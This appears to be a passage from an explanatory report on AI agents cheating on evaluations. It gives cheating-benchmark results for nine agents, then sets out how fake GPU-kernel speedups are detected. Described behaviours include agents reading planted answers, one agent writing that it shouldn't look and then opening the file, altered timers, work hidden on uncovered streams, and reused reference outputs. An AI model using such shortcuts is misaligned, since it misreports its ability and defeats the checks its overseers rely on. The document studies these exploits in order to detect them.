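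The benchmark has ten categories. In nine of them, the result is the share of runs in which the agent tried to cheat, except that the software category counts a task if any attempt at it involved cheating. The tenth measures sycophancy, by how far a model shifts its estimate of a probability towards the user's opinion or financial interest. The overall figure is the average of all ten. These are the results for the nine agents, with three of the categories:

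| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Creative writing | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 5% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 100% | 5% |
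| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 100% | 15% |

The averages don't show how widely each model's behavior varies by type of task. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the original fix in the software tasks, but it tried to read another candidate's story in every writing task. This may be because developers have trained their models to leave the well-known Git leak alone, and that training doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. Claude Opus 5.5 has by far the lowest overall rate, and more than half of that rate comes from mathematics, where the model opened a planted archive containing a claimed proof in 62% of runs.

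Phan and colleagues planted a shortcut in most of the tasks, made the work difficult, and gave every category equal weight, so their overall figures aren't the chance that an agent will cheat on an ordinary job. They warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planned. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* nonetheless presents the overall figures as each model's probability of cheating and discusses what they mean for businesses choosing a model.

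Whether all of this behaviour counts as cheating depends on unstated expectations. Phan and colleagues argue that an interviewer doesn't need to list every forbidden act, and that an explicit ban would make the task a test of following instructions. This is reasonable for a task presented as an assessment of the agent's own ability. But in some runs the agent may have misunderstood what was allowed. When they changed the request in their chess task from beating the best chess algorithms to showing chess ability against other players, the cheating rate fell sharply. An agent told to beat the best algorithms might well have thought it could use a chess engine.

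The researchers also added a line to the prompts telling the agent either to submit its own work or not to cheat. These reminders could reduce cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often when told to do its own work. Mantas Mazeika, one of the paper's authors, told IT Brew that such instructions can sometimes manage the problem effectively, but that as agents improve, they may find new ways around the instructions.

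In one run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability. After the checker had rejected seven designs, the agent searched for a colleague's submitted work. It wrote that using the work would misrepresent its own abilities and that it shouldn't look, then opened the file with its next command. This is strong evidence that the agent had recognised the rule, though it doesn't explain why the agent broke it anyway. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty didn't cheat less often.

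On a matched set of tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models did. They found fewer of the clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found. Lower skill could explain why they found fewer clues, but the smaller share they acted on suggests that newer models are also more inclined to use shortcuts. This evidence is imperfect because using a shortcut also takes some skill. GPT-5 still cheated in 95% of its runs on the photograph task.

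The software around a model also affects how often it cheats. Phan and colleagues normally tested each model with its developer's own agent program, which supplies the tools and standing instructions. When they moved Muse Spark 1.3 to a general-purpose program, its average cheating rate outside the sycophancy category rose from 42% to 97%. The same change made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's average, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 58% in board games.

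## How spurious gains are detected and what the checks miss

The quickest check on a claimed speedup is to work out, without running the kernel, whether the GPU could have done the work in the claimed time. A GPU can do only so many calculations and move only so many bytes per second. If the claimed time is too short, either the kernel skipped some of the work or the timer missed some of it.

### Comparing the time with the hardware limit

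The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, in its notes on KernelBench v0.1, gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an H100 in the 16-bit format BF16. Each number in the product needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the task takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion of these a second. It also has to read two matrices and write one, about 100 million bytes in total, and its main memory moves at most 3.35 trillion bytes a second.

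$$t_{\text{arithmetic}} = \frac{137 \times 10^{9}}{990 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.138\ \text{ms}, \qquad t_{\text{memory}} = \frac{0.1 \times 10^{9}}{3.35 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.03\ \text{ms}$$

The GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the shortest possible runtime is the larger of the two times, 0.138 ms. If the reference takes 0.5 ms, the largest possible speedup is 0.5/0.138, or about 3.6x. A claim of 10x is false even if the kernel passed every correctness test. Real kernels lose time starting up and reading some data more than once, so the lab recommends a closer look at any kernel that comes near this limit.

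Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a result that fails this check. The start-up's agent wrote a kernel for AMD's MI300X chip with a reported speedup of 104.89x and a reported running time of 0.02 ms. The task multiplies its input by a 16,384 by 16,384 table of weights, about 1.07 billion bytes in all. At the chip's peak memory speed of about 5.3 trillion bytes a second, reading the weights alone takes 0.2 ms, ten times the reported total. The largest possible speedup was therefore about 10x. Wafer's staff investigated because the number looked wrong.

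An exploit can also stay within the limit. If a correct kernel for the matrix example runs at half the GPU's peak speed, it takes 0.277 ms, a speedup of 1.8x. A version that skips 40% of the work takes 0.166 ms, a speedup of 3.0x, which is still physically possible. In general, a kernel that runs at a fraction *u* of peak speed has to skip more than 1 − *u* of the work before its time falls below the limit. The check therefore catches kernels that do almost no work but misses those that do most of it. One of the false softmax kernels that Agarwal and colleagues found had a speedup of only 1.74x.

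A correct kernel can beat a time limit that was calculated for the wrong algorithm. If one of the two matrices is diagonal, an evaluator who counts operations for an ordinary multiplication still gets a limit of 0.138 ms. But a kernel that scales each row directly only has to read one full matrix and write another, which can take as little as 0.02 ms, almost seven times faster. In a more extreme case, the mean of a softmax, which is one of the tasks METR removed, a correct program doesn't have to read its input at all. A time below the limit shows only that the program did less work than the evaluator assumed, so someone still has to check whether the skipped work was necessary.

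### Running the kernel again under different conditions

Independent replication is most useful when the second tester changes the test. An X user exposed the AI CUDA Engineer's supposed 150x kernel by running it before the reference program instead of after. Another run on Sakana's own harness could have given the same false result. Reversing the order catches only kernels that reuse the reference's answer, because a kernel that computes its own wrong answer gives the same output in either position.

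Wafer's staff retested their kernel by hand with their existing checks, and it passed again. The kernel had requested 65,792 bytes of the fast memory that a group of threads shares, 256 more than the chip provides. The version of AMD's software that Wafer was using didn't report an error, so the kernel ran and returned garbage. The task ends in a softmax over 16,384 numbers, whose correct values are around 0.00006, so the garbage was within the tolerance of 0.001. When the staff tried a newer version of AMD's software, the kernel would not run.

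Wafer then added a check that runs a kernel several times on the same input and compares the outputs bit by bit. The garbage changed from run to run, so this check catches the kernel even on the old software. It also catches race conditions, in which the result depends on which thread finishes first. Wafer had taken most of its defences from DeepReinforce, the team behind CUDA-L1. DeepReinforce's code already ran each kernel several times to compare timings, but it discarded the outputs.

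A kernel that makes the same mistake every time passes this test. The false ReLU always returns its input, so its outputs are identical. Leftover memory can also stay the same if PyTorch keeps supplying the same block, so Wafer also empties PyTorch's pool of free memory between timed runs. A strict comparison can also reject a correct kernel. If the kernel's threads add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, rounding can change the last digits.

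### Hidden inputs and formal proofs

Hidden inputs catch kernels that work only on the test data. Zhang and colleagues used four sets of them, and the set with reversed signs caught most of the failures. The tripled inputs are meant to expose overflow, and the inputs divided by 100 are meant to expose faults such as division by a very small variance. None of these sets can expose a timing error. A kernel can also still pass if its mistakes average out, as Kimi's did on the hinge loss.

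*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* tests kernels on automatically varied inputs and compares their outputs with those of a reference in more precise 64-bit arithmetic. Nine of its 24 kernels had planted mistakes, such as a missing square root or a missing factor of 0.5 in GELU. The method caught all nine and passed all 15 correct kernels, but with so few bugs the true detection rate could be as low as about 72%. The planted bugs also imitate copying errors, which are probably easier to catch than code tailored to pass a test.

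Zhang and colleagues suggest having a second language model read each finished kernel, guess what it assumes about its input, and write a test that breaks the assumption. For the false ReLU, that test would contain negative numbers. The model that wrote the kernel could not fit its code to the test, because the test would be written afterward. The check would work only if the second model spotted the assumption.

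A proof that two kernels are equivalent covers every input at once. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a program that checks whether two kernels compute the same function. Volta is sound, meaning it never certifies two kernels as equivalent when they aren't. For a defined class of kernels it is also complete, so it can certify every pair that is equivalent. It handles convolutions, matrix multiplications and several kinds of attention.

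Other proof systems cover less. *ProofWright* (2025) describes one that uses language-model agents to prepare CUDA kernels for formal verification, averaging about three minutes per kernel. It proved that 74% of the generated Level 1 kernels access memory safely and that their threads don't interfere with one another. It also found errors that ordinary tests had missed. But a kernel can be safe in this sense and still compute the wrong function, and ProofWright proved equivalence only for some operations that treat each number separately, as ReLU does. *LARK* (2026), a later paper on proofs for generated kernels, adds that ProofWright's equivalence proofs need manual preparation of each kernel and hand-checked annotations.

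Even a complete proof of correctness doesn't cover running time, so a kernel that hides its work on a second stream would still pass.

### Keeping the candidate away from the scorer

All these tests assume that the candidate can't read the answers or change its own score. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents, using a program built to exploit the evaluations. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of the benchmarks (roughly 100% on one of the six), about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

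The test shows that a program can get a perfect score on these benchmarks without any of the ability they are supposed to measure, so a score alone can't show whether an agent has that ability. It doesn't show that any company's published score is false, because the Berkeley team built its program to find flaws that an ordinary agent might never come across. The researchers blame a systemic failure to isolate the agent from the evaluation. Hao Wang, the doctoral student who led the work, told Buntz that many benchmark developers skip the design stages that traditional software projects had.

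Isolation prevents a candidate from copying answers or altering the timer, but it can't correct a loose tolerance. Kernels are also harder to isolate than most programs, because the candidate and the timer have to use the same GPU.

Publishing evaluation code makes it easier to exploit. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, describe live GPU programming competitions in which everyone can read the scoring code. They found several exploits that got past the verifier, including some that altered timers and some that produced physically impossible scores. Comparing scores with the hardware limit should have caught the impossible ones. They responded with KernelGuard, an extra layer of checks that they run in live competitions. Keeping the scoring code secret would remove some opportunities to cheat, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding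 the code's faults. Publishing the code but keeping the test inputs secret is probably better.

### Reading the code

Some shortcuts can only be found in the code. If a submission uses PyTorch to do the work in place of its own kernel, its output is correct and its timing is accurate. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* describes a check called static reachability analysis, which starts from a program's entry point and determines which parts can run. It detects custom kernels that the model wrote but never called. It misses a kernel that runs but only copies its input, so the developers also use a language model as a judge.

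Simple automatic checks look for known patterns and miss new ones. Agarwal and colleagues used a checker that looked for calls to ready-made libraries, so it did not flag their two false softmax kernels, which contained no such calls. Lin and colleagues found submissions that carried compiled machine code as a text string, which left reviewers with no readable source to check.

A language model can judge code that no fixed rule covers. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a detector for GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to speed up existing software. After a solution passes the benchmark's tests, the detector asks GPT-5 several times whether the solution cheats and takes the majority answer. The detector looks for tampering with the evaluation, code fitted to the tests, and speed gained by removing features.

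For robust-kbench, Lange and colleagues built three language-model verifiers to screen kernels before the GPU test. The first predicted whether a kernel would compile, with an accuracy of 0.82. The second looked for memory errors (0.80) and the third for numerical errors (0.73). These are ordinary faults, and none of the verifiers was tuned to recognise cheating.

The evidence for these accuracies is thin. Lange and colleagues tuned each verifier on only 30 kernels, half of them correct, so guessing would score 0.5. With 30 kernels, a measured accuracy of 0.73 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 0.56 to 0.86. They also seem to have measured the accuracies on the same kernels they used to choose the prompts, which tends to inflate the results. The verifiers reportedly did about as well on some 20 new kernels, also a small sample.

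An accuracy of 80% is less useful when exploits are rare. Suppose a search produces 1,000 kernels, 10 of which are exploits, and a verifier judges 80% of each kind correctly. It flags 8 of the 10 exploits and 198 of the 990 legitimate kernels, so only about 4% of the 206 flagged kernels are exploits. A verifier that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99% but would catch no exploits.

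The same verifier is much more useful on a group that contains more exploits:

| Exploits among 1,000 kernels | Exploits flagged | Honest kernels flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Exploits are concentrated among the fastest kernels, so a verifier is more useful there than on the whole archive. Requiring two models to agree before flagging a kernel also reduces false alarms. In Zhang and colleagues' audit of 453 kernels, this cut the number of flags from 48 to six. But two models can miss the same fault, and in this audit eight faulty convolutions also passed because only one model had flagged them.

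False alarms did little harm when Lange and colleagues used their verifiers to screen kernels, because each wrong rejection removed only one attempt from the search. The screening raised the share of kernels that passed the GPU test by up to 30%. A false alarm is more serious if it removes a genuine record from a leaderboard or leads to someone being accused of cheating.

### SOL-ExecBench

NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench, from March 2026, combines most of these methods. Lin and colleagues used a language model to extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 mostly recent AI models and chose 235 as tasks, 189 from the forward pass and 46 from the backward pass. Most tasks run at about 16 different input sizes on a B200, a newer NVIDIA GPU than the H100. Before finalizing the tasks, the researchers ran their own optimizing agent on the candidates and dropped those where it got a high speedup by exploiting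 an ambiguity in the task description.

For each task, a tool called SOLAR estimates the hardware limit, which the benchmark calls the speed of light (SOL). SOLAR traces the PyTorch reference, counts the necessary operations and bytes on the assumption that a kernel fuses steps wherever possible, and takes the larger of the two times. The score for a correct kernel is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}}{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}}$$

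where *T*<sub>k</sub> is the kernel's time, *T*<sub>b</sub> the baseline's time and *T*<sub>SOL</sub> the limit. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 200 scores 0.25, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1. An incorrect kernel scores 0.

This score measures how close a kernel comes to the hardware limit, which had almost no correlation (0.10) with speedup over PyTorch across the benchmark. A kernel can be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows. The agent's median score of 0.732, measured against the PyTorch reference, corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between the reference and the limit.

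Because no score exceeds 1, a single false record can't inflate the average much. Replacing one score of 0.5 with a false 1 raises the average over 235 tasks by only 0.002. The false kernel would still rank first for its task, though. If a kernel beats the limit, Lin and colleagues inspect both the kernel and the limit, because SOLAR uses only the shapes of the inputs and would therefore miss the shortcut for a diagonal matrix.

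The harness also guards against the timing exploits described earlier. It copies the inputs to new memory addresses before each timed run, counts the program's threads, requires an ordinary PyTorch array as output, and checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions. A language model reads every submission before it runs. These checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
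|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work on hidden streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Cached output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row gives the remainder, assuming no submission appears in two categories. It includes kernels that stopped doing the calculation after passing the correctness check, and kernels that moved work to background threads or used another PyTorch feature to run it in parallel.

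The largest category is the most debatable. Lin and colleagues allow a kernel to use lower precision internally if its output stays within a tight tolerance, so the number of violations depends on where they set that limit. Without this category, the rejection rate is about 8%. Altered timing functions are much harder to explain as honest work, and they account for more than a fifth of the rejections.

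The 14.5% figure leaves out exploits that the checks missed and may include legitimate kernels that the language model wrongly flagged, so it isn't the true rate of cheating. It also comes from only one agent system, which was trying to make kernels as fast as possible.

It can be hard to tell a trick from a bug. One rejected kernel used CUDA Graph to record its work and replay it, but the calculation ran on a stream that the recording didn't cover. The first pass filled the output with correct numbers, and the timed replays then did nothing. Lin and colleagues call this a particularly sophisticated exploit, but a programmer could cause the same behavior by forgetting to pass the right stream.

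The defences have drawbacks. The harness bans extra streams, which some legitimate kernels use, and its memory management can disadvantage kernels written outside PyTorch on tasks that need more than half of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA also keeps its optimized baselines private, so outsiders can reproduce a kernel's running time but not its official score. A person reviews any faster kernel from the agent that could become a new baseline before it is adopted, because new exploits still appear occasionally.

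### Who caught the main cases

| Case | Who caught it | Sign | Before or after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that reused the reference's answer, February 2025 | METR | Implausible speed | Before |
| AI CUDA Engineer, 150x | An X user | Slow when rerun, wrong when run first | After |
| CUDA-L1, 18x | Reported by its developers | Work on streams the timer didn't cover | Unclear |
| Laguna M.1 on SWE-bench Pro | Poolside's staff | A jump that other benchmarks didn't show | Before |
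| Softmax kernel, 283x | Agarwal and colleagues | Physically impossible speed | Before |
| Softmax kernel on an AMD chip, 104.89x | Wafer | Implausible speed | Before |
| False ReLU, 374x | Zhang and colleagues | Wrong output on negative inputs | Before |

In most of these cases, the first sign was a number that somebody found hard to believe. The researchers' automatic harness had usually passed the kernel. Developers caught most of the errors in the table before publication, but that share is misleading because developers don't write about exploits they miss, and outsiders can test only the kernels that developers release.

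The cases in the table are also unusually extreme. A 374x speedup attracts attention, but nobody is likely to investigate a false 1.3x speedup on instinct, because it looks like ordinary progress. Systematic tests such as hidden inputs are therefore more important for small gains.

### Can a harness be hardened enough?

Wafer is optimistic, arguing that every evaluation also tests the defences and that each exploit developers catch makes it harder for the next one to get past the checks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has found that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect. It calls designing a robust score an open problem and strongly recommends inspecting any high-scoring output, even after all the automatic checks. Baslak and colleagues also describe cheat-proofing as unsolved.

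The two views are partly compatible, because repairs can make exploits rarer while leaving the ones that are hardest to detect. Even the lower exploit rate may be too high for a long search. In the earlier example of a 300-attempt search, cutting the exploit rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would lower the chance of a false record from 78% to about 14%. Over 250 tasks, that would still leave about 35 false records.

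How long a repair lasts seems to depend on its type. An AI system can get around a rule against a particular function call by using a different one. Giving a kernel fresh inputs at new addresses, or waiting for the whole GPU before stopping the timer, prevents the exploit however the kernel is written. Wafer's comparison of repeated outputs is similarly broad because it doesn't depend on why the memory contains garbage. But repairing the harness cannot determine how much precision a user needs or which inputs a task should cover, and many of the disputed kernels exploit those choices.

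A team that wants to publish a few fast kernels can probably make its harness good enough, because it can also inspect each one by hand. The lab's warning matters more for reinforcement learning, because a training run may score many thousands of kernels that nobody reads, and an exploit can change the model before anyone notices it.
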